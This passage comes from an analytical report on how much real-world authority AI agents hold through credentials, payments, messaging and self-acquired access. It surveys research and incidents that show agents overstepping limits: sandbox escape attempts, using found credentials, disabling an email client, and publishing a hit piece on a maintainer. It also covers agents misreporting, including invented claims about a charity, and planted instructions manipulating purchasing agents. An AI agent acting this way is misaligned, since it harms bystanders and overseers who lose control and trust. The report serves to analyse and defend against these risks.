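Agents can try a digital action many times because each failure costs little, as in the earlier example of 20,000 agents trying to escape a sandbox. If each attempt instead required hiring someone for an hour at $50, which Qazinform reports is a typical rate on RentAHuman, the 20,000 attempts would cost $1 million. They would also give thousands of people a chance to notice what was happening.

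A model can use a lot of computation if it directs every robot movement. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that direct control used 1.132 billion tokens over 50 robot tasks, or about 22.6 million per task. Letting a specialised robot-control model handle some of the movement reduced the average to about 12.5 million.

Connected devices are the main exception to these limits, because their owners have already bought and installed them. An agent with access to 10,000 heaters through one service could change all their settings about as easily as it could change 10,000 database records.

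A digital effect can be harder to repair than a physical one. Nobody can make a stolen password secret again, while someone can switch a light back on in a second. Nassi and colleagues class the privacy impact of a stolen password as critical and the light's effect on daily life as minor.

### Whether "digital only" describes an agent on the internet

"Digital only" can accurately describe an agent's permissions if none of its tools operates a machine, but it describes the agent's authority poorly if the agent has open internet access. Such an agent may be able to write to a person, order from a company or log in to a service that controls a device. Some of these actions require a credential or a payment, but emailing a caretaker to ask them to unlock a door may need only an email account and a caretaker who believes the message.

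The label is more accurate for an agent in a container with no network connection, provided no machine acts automatically on its output. Even then, a person may act on the output. For an online agent, a reviewer would learn more from a list of the devices its accounts control, the services that accept its orders and the people it can contact.

One reply is that the distinction still works in practice because physical routes remain slow, costly and subject to many checks. Much of the evidence supports this. Astra rarely succeeded on real robots, GPT-5 depended on staff to load ingredients, and GPT-4's CAPTCHA expired while the model waited for a person. Zhu and Cai conclude that robots and automated laboratories have been shown to work within limits, but not to work reliably without supervision.

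Slowness and the need for human help limit agents less when they control connected devices, which can respond quickly and may need no further help from a person. Slowness also protects only if someone is watching and can intervene. Some obstacles are shrinking too. Opus 4.7 needed minutes for robot tasks that had taken people hours less than a year earlier. A better model won't shorten a 20-hour reaction or remove a machine's built-in speed limit, but it may overcome obstacles that depend on expertise.

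Physical agents are not always riskier than digital ones. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory agent limited to approved procedures, with interlocks that block unsafe operations, may be more trustworthy than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and credentials.

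## Money, credentials and accounts

An agent that orders a product or unlocks a door through an online service needs the service to accept its login, its payment or both. The account and the money usually belong to a person or a company, so the agent's access includes whatever its credentials let it do in the owner's name.

### Borrowed logins, tokens and separate accounts

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent a person's password, or let it work in a browser where that person is already logged in. The agent then has all of that person's rights, and its actions appear to the service under that person's name. A second option is a token that permits only certain requests. A third is a separate account for the agent, with its own name, permissions and records.

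*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of letting an agent buy a flight. The user could put a credit card number in the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the budget then holds only if the model follows that instruction. The paper recommends authorising the agent on a booking service that stores the card details and enforces a spending limit.

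When many employees share one agent, the company can limit it to the rights of the employee making the request. Goel discusses on-behalf-of tokens, which enforce this limit. The company needs extra software to manage these tokens, and tokens with narrow permissions can interrupt legitimate work.

### A delegated login, step by step

Many services issue limited tokens through a standard called OAuth 2.0. Suppose a user wants an agent to add a dentist's appointment to an online calendar:

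1. **Request.** The agent's software sends the user to the calendar company's login page, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes.
2. **Consent.** The user logs in on that page, so the agent never sees the password, and accepts or refuses the request.
3. **Token.** The calendar company issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each later request.
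4. **Scope.** The calendar service checks whether the token covers each request and rejects any that it doesn't.
5. **Expiry.** The access token stops working after a set time, often about an hour. The company may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.
6. **Revocation.** The user can withdraw consent in the account settings, which stops the software from getting new tokens.

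The token will probably allow far more than the task requires:

| | What the task needs | What a typical calendar token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Add one event | Add, change and delete events |
| Data | Whether the user is free on Tuesday afternoon | Titles, guests and notes for every event |
| Time | A few minutes | An hour, or months with a refresh token |

The request already covers more access than the task needs, because the calendar company defined its scopes for applications in general. The user often can't narrow it at the consent step, where the only choice may be to accept or refuse the whole scope. South and colleagues note that OAuth had to let access continue while the user is offline. This suits an agent that works overnight, but it also means access can easily outlast the task.

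Revoking an agent's access token may not take effect immediately. Some services check a token without contacting the company that issued it, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If the agent makes one request a second and the token has half an hour left, another 1,800 requests can succeed.

### Proposals for identifying agents

An ordinary token may not tell a service that an AI agent is acting, or what its user asked it to do. South and colleagues propose using three linked tokens:

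- **The user's ID token** identifies the person, as in an ordinary online login.
- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- **The delegation token**, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires or how to revoke it.

In one example, an agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The patient's file includes a video that the agent can't process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's warning that it didn't use everything in the file. If the agent had told the portal that it was an agent and what its limitations were, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

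Writing the permissions is harder than signing them. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the limits in ordinary language, a model turn them into formal rules, and the user review the rules. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as folders and databases, because these are easier to list than everything a task might involve. But users may miss translation errors, and South and colleagues leave testing of the model's reliability as a translator to future work. Planted text could also influence the model that writes the rules. The company that verifies the tokens may be able to track which services an agent uses.

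Agents can also delegate to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of recent research, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent permissions from being added at each further delegation. The original permissions may still be poorly chosen, particularly if a model selected them.

Delegation chains also complicate revocation. In VERA, one of the systems in the review, an agent shared by several others stays available as long as at least one independent line of authorisation is valid. If two departments authorise a purchasing agent and one withdraws its authorisation, the other can keep using the agent. Someone trying to stop the agent because it was malfunctioning would have to revoke both authorisations.

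In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In the paper, which set no requirements, NIST proposed a demonstration project based on existing standards, including OAuth, and asked for comments on how to identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to a responsible person.

### How much an agent can spend

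A payment credential can limit the amount of each payment, the total, the payees and the period in which the agent may spend. How much a company loses in the end also depends on whether it can get the money back. Before any recovery, the most it can lose is

Maximum loss = the smaller of B and t × min(n × a, D)

where a is the limit on each payment, n is the number of payments the agent can make in a day, D is the daily cap, t is the number of days before someone stops the agent, and B is all the money it can reach.

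Suppose an agent can make 500 payments a day of up to $100 each, with no cap on total daily spending and enough money in the account to cover them. It can spend 500 × $100 = $50,000 a day. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the company can lose $150,000. With a daily spending cap of $300, the same fault costs at most $900.

The $900 figure depends on how the bank defines a day. A fault that starts on Monday evening and ends 72 hours later spans four calendar days, so a cap that resets at midnight would allow $1,200. The cap also has to cover the company's agents together, since ten agents with separate $300 caps can spend $3,000 a day.

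Approval thresholds have a similar gap. If a person must approve payments above $100, an agent can still make ten payments of $99 without approval. Catching this requires software that keeps a record of earlier payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one such system, Bounded Agents, which tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions.

A $300 cap wouldn't work for a company whose agent makes hundreds of payments a day. That company might get more protection from a list of approved payees, which would stop a fraudster from directing money to a new account. The list wouldn't prevent duplicate orders to an approved supplier, and it would offer little protection if it included a marketplace where anyone can sell.

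### Card payments and cryptocurrency transfers

A cardholder can dispute a charge, and the card issuer may then take the money back from the merchant. This protection is strongest when someone else used the card without permission. If the cardholder gave an agent the card and the agent bought the wrong thing, the issuer may treat the payment as authorised, and the cardholder may have to rely on the merchant's returns policy.

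Normally, no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer after the network confirms it. The sender depends on the recipient to return the money, or on an exchange or currency issuer to freeze it before the recipient moves it. An agent that holds the private key to an ordinary wallet can transfer everything in it. Some wallets enforce spending limits in their own software, which makes them safer for an agent to use.

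An agent's spending limit can matter more than its means of payment. Suppose a company recovers 80% of faulty card payments and none of its cryptocurrency transfers (these rates are invented). In the example above, the uncapped agent could cost the company 20% of $150,000, or $30,000, by card, while the agent with the $300 daily cap could cost it only $900 in cryptocurrency.

### Proving what the user approved

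When an agent buys something, the seller and the bank need to know whether the user agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, handles this with what Google calls mandates. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the mandates as cryptographically signed and reports that Google developed the protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

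In the launch version, a user who is present signs a mandate that lists the items and the price. A user who will be away signs one in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent looks for a purchase that meets them. Changing a signed mandate invalidates the signature, so the agent can't raise the limit undetected.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. At launch, the user confirmed a purchase inside the chat application, and a payment company issued a token that worked only for one merchant, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time, so the merchant never needed the card number. This protocol relied more on restricting the payment credential, while Google's relied more on the user's signature.

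A signature is better evidence when the mandate is specific. A user's signature for one pair of shoes at $90 from a named shop leaves little to dispute. But if the user signs for "running shoes under $120", planted text could lead the agent to buy a poor pair at $119, and the payment would still match the mandate.

Proof of approval also affects who bears the loss. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission. A company that privately told its agent to spend at most $50 may therefore still have to pay for a larger purchase if the seller never saw that limit. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this law, developed for human agents, will apply to AI agents. They argue that verifiable delegation would reduce reliance on appearances because the seller could check the limits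 directly.

### Magentic Marketplace

Spending caps and signatures don't ensure that an agent chooses a good seller. Bansal and colleagues tested how agents choose sellers in a simulated market, where assistant agents represented customers looking for meals or for building contractors, and other agents represented the businesses. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay.

A purchase counted as successful only if it included everything the customer had asked for. The researchers valued a successful purchase at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, buying the right one for $20 leaves the customer $20 better off. Paying $20 to a restaurant that lacks one of the requested features leaves the customer $20 worse off, even though the agent stayed within its budget.

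Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three businesses that best matched each request. With an ordinary keyword search, more results led to worse outcomes. When the number of results rose from three to 100 in one of the restaurant tests, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers then had businesses add false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or planted instructions to their descriptions. Several of these tactics worked on GPT-4o and two smaller open models, and planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

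But in some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer it received every time, as did GPT-4o. Across all conditions, the models accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their prices or products.

All the customers and businesses were synthetic, and newer models may choose better. But the experiment shows a kind of loss that payment limits don't prevent, because each payment could be small, authorised and made to a genuine business.

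### Project Vend

Real shops run by agents show how an agent can lose money without making a bad payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, stocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

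Claudius lost money mainly through its prices. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to employees who asked for them and handed out some items free. A limit on outgoing payments would have covered the purchase of the cubes but not the decision to sell them at a loss. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A limit on outgoing payments wouldn't have covered that either, because the money would have come from customers.

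A December report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could now browse suppliers' websites and always see what each item had cost. Anthropic still didn't let it pay suppliers directly, so that it would check with a person before buying. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent, a chief executive which had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite this agent. The two agents used the same model and shared many weaknesses. Requiring Claudius to follow a procedure, such as checking costs and delivery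 times before quoting a price, helped more than adding the chief executive.

The agents could also commit the shop to future spending. At an employee's suggestion, they prepared to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. The shop would have paid nothing up front, but it would have owed $540 if the price had reached $2 a pound. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A limit on spending therefore has to cover contracts, refunds and prices as well as payments.

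Claudius also had trouble working out who had the authority to give orders. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one of the names. Claudius then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. The project's overseers had to intervene.

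A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, handled a similar trick better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked Vendo to buy items for a conference. One sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, and Vendo rejected it. But Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. The company would need the bank's records to know what such an agent had spent. A tight daily spending cap might have blocked the legitimate late orders.

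### Andon Market

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, which quotes The New York Times, the founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card. Moneywise calls it a credit card. The worst case depends on which it was, because a debit card normally limits spending to the account balance, while a credit card also allows debt.

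One of the founders told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of about $100,000. But according to the same report, Andon Labs' staff opened the bank and email accounts and continued to approve significant purchases, so Luna had less independence than the founder's description suggests.

The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had lost $13,000 by late April. Luna, the agent, made some questionable choices, such as ordering too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). But new shops often lose money, and the total doesn't show how much of the loss came from the agent's mistakes rather than the ordinary costs of opening.

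### Giving an agent its own account

An agent's actions are easier to trace when it has its own account. If Luna had used a founder's personal card, the bank statement would have mixed the agent's purchases with the founder's. With a separate account, the company can see what the agent bought, give it fewer rights than any employee has, and close the account without locking anyone else out.

An account can let an agent keep working after the people who set it up stop paying attention. An employee's token may stop working when the employee leaves, but an agent's account may stay open because nobody remembers it. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A bank account also lets an agent receive money, so the agent may no longer need a person to fund each task. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that more capable AI systems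 may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

An agent can have a separate identity without most of this independence. A company could open the account in its own name, label it as the agent's, set an expiry date and transfer any income to an account the agent can't use. Only a person should be able to raise the limits, extend the expiry date or issue further credentials. South and colleagues' design fits this arrangement because it gives the agent its own ID but links each delegation to a user who can revoke it.

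These controls cause problems when the agent's work is urgent or continuous. If an account expires on Friday, the agent may be unable to pay a supplier on Saturday, and the owner may remove the expiry date to avoid the inconvenience. The agent's actions would still be traceable, but the account could stay open indefinitely.

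## Messages, posts and phone calls

An agent with an email account can affect people who never agreed to deal with it. Sending a message is a kind of write access, but it changes what a person knows, believes or does next instead of changing a record, so restoring a backup can't undo it. An inbox also accepts email from almost any stranger, subject to a spam filter, while a database can reject changes from an account that lacks permission.

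### Five channels

| Channel | Who is affected | Do they know it is an AI? | What the sender can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the user | The user, and anyone who relies on the user | Usually | Most errors, if the user hasn't acted yet |
| Internal message | Colleagues | Often, if the agent has a labelled account | The sender can often edit or delete it, but not what colleagues have already read |
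| External email | People outside the company | Only if the email or address makes it clear | Very little, though a second email can correct the first |
| Public post | Anyone, including a person it describes | Depends on the account, and copies may lose the label | The original, but not copies or articles based on it |
| Live call | Usually one person | Only if the agent discloses it or the voice gives it away | Nothing already heard, though the agent can correct itself |

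Messages tend to reach more people and become harder to withdraw from the first row to the fourth. A live call usually reaches only one person, but it comes last because that person hears the agent's words as it produces them, so nobody can review them first. The rows describe only who receives a message first, and that person may forward an internal message to a journalist.

A correction can fix a wrong delivery date if it arrives before anyone acts on it, but it can't make a salary secret again, and it may miss many of the people who read a false accusation. The agent may also be unable to make the correction. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that had no tool for deleting emails and disabled its whole email client instead. Other agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

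### False statements

An agent can harm people by disclosing something true, such as a colleague's pay, or by telling them something false. In AI Village, a project where agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals, the agents made many false statements.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, most of which contained errors or invented claims. One agent had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, the only charity that answered, declined to use it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had validated the tool. The agents exaggerated this claim as they repeated it. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though its own notes recorded the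 refusal.

Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning, but a charity that relied on the claim would still have been misled. Only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Their failure to reach people isn't a dependable safeguard, since an agent in the same project later worked out how to find developers' real addresses, even when their public profiles hid them.

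### Volume

Messages that are harmless one at a time can become a burden in large numbers. In December 2025, AI Village's organisers asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, mostly to developers and educators.

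According to the page's AI-written summary, which is labeled as possibly inaccurate, one agent had reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, but the agents had received only one confirmed positive response. They had carefully verified that each email was sent, but it was much harder to find out whether anyone wanted it. The software developer Dan Abramov complained that spamming people was not kindness, and Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Willison adds that the emails infuriated Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go language.

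The organisers then banned unsolicited emails, but the agents switched to preparing contributions to open-source projects, and within an hour the organisers had banned those too. Limiting how many emails each agent can send would also do little to help a well-known developer who gets one polite email from each of a thousand agents.

Agents send more messages when they have mistakes to correct. Willison quotes an account of an agent that managed a café and often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders it had got wrong. He objects that such experiments take up the time of people who haven't agreed to take part.

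### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, and he had written up this task as a learning exercise for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, and Willison notes that it replied to the closed request with a link to the post.

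The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent used OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents, in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish posts and comment on GitHub. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

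Nobody has verified this account. Activity records show that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but the records don't rule out an earlier instruction to retaliate. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

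The agent published an apology but left the original post up. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a response. About a quarter of the comments he saw online still sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but it fits the difficulty of correcting public posts when many readers see only one side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article containing AI-generated quotations falsely attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted the error.

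### Influence as a way around permissions

An agent that has no permission to reset passwords but can message the help desk could get around the restriction by convincing an employee to reset one, without breaking into anything. GPT-4 did something similar when it got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent's authority depends on what the people it can contact are able and willing to do. A conservative bound on that authority includes everything any of those people has permission to do. For an agent that can email anyone, this bound is too large to be useful, so a reviewer also needs some idea of how likely people are to do what it asks.

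Even a low success rate matters when an agent can make many attempts, as with agents trying to escape a sandbox. If each of 100 employees independently has a 2% chance of granting an improper request, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. A company can reduce that chance by having the help desk check each request against a record the agent can't edit.

### How persuasive the models are

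Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic:

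| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid for about eight hours of preparation. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards, but their own improvement was not statistically significant.

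The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

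The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

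The experiments show that models can persuade strangers when researchers instruct them to, but not how often a deployed agent would try. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation, whereas an employee can ignore an agent's message. Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from breaking a company's rules, so the donation result can't be used to estimate how many employees would reset a password.

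The fading of persuasion is less reassuring for access than for political opinion, because an agent needs an employee to agree only once. By the time the employee regrets the decision, the agent may already have used the password. The results on length suggest limiting how much an agent can write when it asks for approval. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, and their restricted AI was still as persuasive as trained debaters.

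### Rules on disclosure and automated calls

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on this duty in July. Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that, under these guidelines, agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people must build in disclosure wherever contact is reasonably likely. Calling the agent an "assistant" is not enough on its own.

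The guidelines are not binding, but breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the disclosure must come no later than the first interaction. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must, in some cases, label it.

Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI agent, but he didn't know who was running it. The duty to name the person behind an agent would therefore have helped him more than an "AI" label, but that duty is hard to enforce when the operator is anonymous.

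The United States relies more on state laws and rules for particular channels. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. The law does not clearly cover an agent that argues with a software maintainer.

The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the requirement covers AI-generated voices. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, which member states apply through national law, requires prior consent for marketing calls by automated systems.

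Email rules are looser in the United States than in the EU. In the United States, a company may send unsolicited commercial email if it meets certain requirements, such as letting recipients opt out. The EU generally requires consent for marketing emails, with an exception for existing customers. AI Village's thank-you emails probably fall outside both sets of rules because they weren't selling anything.

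### Approving drafts

A company can let an agent write messages but require a person to send them. If a reviewer spends one minute on each draft, 300 emails take five hours. One minute may be enough to notice a rude tone or a wrong recipient, but not to discover that Heifer had declined the benefits tool. If checking the facts takes five minutes per email, the batch takes 25 hours, and the company may be better off writing fewer emails.

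Checking a sample takes less work than checking every draft, but it misses many errors. Suppose each draft independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious falsehood. A reviewer who reads 20 drafts has about a 64% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Finding one helps only if the company then holds back the whole batch.

Restricting recipients takes less work than reading every draft. AI Village's organisers now let agents email only people who have contacted them first. This prevents most unwanted email, but it also blocks useful emails to strangers and doesn't stop an agent from making false statements to someone who has written to it. A company could combine this rule with a daily limit and ask a person to approve only the first message to anyone new.

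Public posts are usually fewer and harder to correct, so reviewing each one is easier to justify. Reading the post about Shambaugh would have taken the operator about five minutes.

Staff can't approve an agent's words before it says them on a live call, but the company can decide beforehand whom the agent may call and why, and give it only the information it needs for that call. An employee can listen and cut the agent off, but then each call takes as much staff time as if the employee had made it.

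## Agents that gain tools, packages and accounts during a task

An agent that persuades a help desk to reset a password gains an account it didn't have before. Agents also gain access in more ordinary ways, such as installing software that a task needs. If a company classifies an agent by its current access, the classification may be wrong an hour later, even if no employee has changed anything.

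Chen and colleagues describe this as a problem of an agent's life cycle. Developers attach tools, logins and permissions when they deploy an agent, but the programs around it keep changing after release. A failure during a task may come from a permission someone granted weeks earlier.

### Six ways access grows

| Addition | What the agent gains | What can remain after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | Whatever the package's code can do under the agent's account | The installed code |
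| MCP server or skill | New functions, or new instructions and scripts | The connection, for later tasks |
| Tool the agent writes | A quicker way to do what it could already do | A script that someone may later run with wider rights |
| Credential it finds | Whatever the credential allows | Any copy the agent saved |
| New account | An identity, often with storage or a way to send messages | The account, until someone closes it |
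| Further agents | More attempts at once, and any access the new agents have of their own | Agents that keep running |

Finding a credential can widen an agent's access the most in a single step, because the credential may carry full administrator rights. Agents do use credentials they find, as happened in Goel's test, in OSWorld 2.0 and in the deletion of PocketOS's database.

We can't tell from these cases how much agents widen their own access in general. To measure that, a researcher would have to list everything an agent can reach at the start and end of many ordinary tasks.

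### Packages that models invent

A package is a bundle of code that other programs can use. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Anyone can publish to either. Installing a package can run its author's code immediately, with the permissions of the account that installs it.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker publishes malicious code under an invented name, the next person or agent to follow the same recommendation installs it. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers can collect the names that popular models invent most often, rather than guess them.

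In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often 16 models named packages that did not exist, using 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same questions to five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, so the best models had barely improved in two years. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models.

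Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one of the 25 contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented at least one package in 2.75% of its answers. If an agent writes 50 pieces of code in a session at that rate, independently of one another, the chance of at least one invented package is

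1 − 0.9725⁵⁰ ≈ 75%

The session would contain 50 × 0.0275 ≈ 1.4 such answers on average. If each involves one invented name and 1.1% of those names have since been registered, the agent would encounter a registered name in about 1.5% of sessions. This estimate assumes attackers choose names at random, but a competent attacker would choose the names that agents invent most often.

Churilov didn't test agents, which can look up a package before installing it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieving relevant information first reduced the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some very small. An agent also gets an error when it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, but once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds. Spracklen and colleagues note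 that checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is safe.

### Skills and MCP servers

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A malicious skill can therefore attack by running code or by telling the model what to do, and reviewing the scripts catches only the malicious code.

An MCP server gives an agent new functions, and a malicious server can describe them in a way that manipulates the model, as a tool's description did in Rai's experiment. An MCP server may also run outside the agent's sandbox. If it runs on someone else's computers, the server's owner can change what a function does without renaming it, so an agent's access can grow while its list of tools stays the same.

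The package figures can't be used to estimate how many skills or servers are malicious, because skills and servers come from different catalogues with different checks. The figures also measure a different problem, since an invented package starts with the model's mistake, whereas a user may choose to connect a malicious server because it appears useful.

### Closure

An agent's closure is everything it can reach by repeatedly using its present access to gain more. Let K₀ be the access it starts with. Then

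Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ together with everything the agent could gain by using only what is in Kᵢ

The closure is the set reached when this process adds nothing new. It depends on what the surrounding systems technically allow, so it includes logins that the agent could use but shouldn't.

Suppose an agent starts with a shell and a network connection in a container. The project folder holds a forgotten token for the company's code repository, and new code in that repository goes through an automated release pipeline. Here is how the set grows:

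| Round | Access the agent uses | Access it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Shell, network connection |
| 1 | Shell and network | Project files, the token, public packages |
| 2 | Token and network | The company's code repository |
| 3 | Repository | Production servers, through the release pipeline |
| 4 | Production servers | Customer database, cloud account |
| 5 | Cloud account | New machines, and agents running on them |

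If the new machines and agents can reach nothing outside this list, a sixth round adds nothing. The agent started with two kinds of access, and its closure contains ten. If the company deletes the token and the agent has no other route to the repository, only four remain: the shell, the network, the project files and public packages.

This calculation is easy for a computer. Each round before the last adds at least one kind of access, so with 200 kinds and 1,000 rules about how one kind leads to another, the calculation needs at most 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 checks. Finding the rules is the hard part, because someone has to know that the token is in the folder and that the pipeline runs with production rights.

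Two agents together can also have a larger closure than either has alone. If one agent holds an encrypted file and the other holds the password, neither can read the file alone, but they can if they exchange messages. A company therefore has to calculate one closure for all agents that can communicate with each other.

Stix and colleagues similarly describe a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control. It covers future systems that have enough access and capability to cause such a loss, and those that could acquire them on their own.

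### The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman result

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a procedure could always work out where access might spread. They represented a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files and shares them with Joe:

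| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | Own | Own |
| Joe | Execute | Read |

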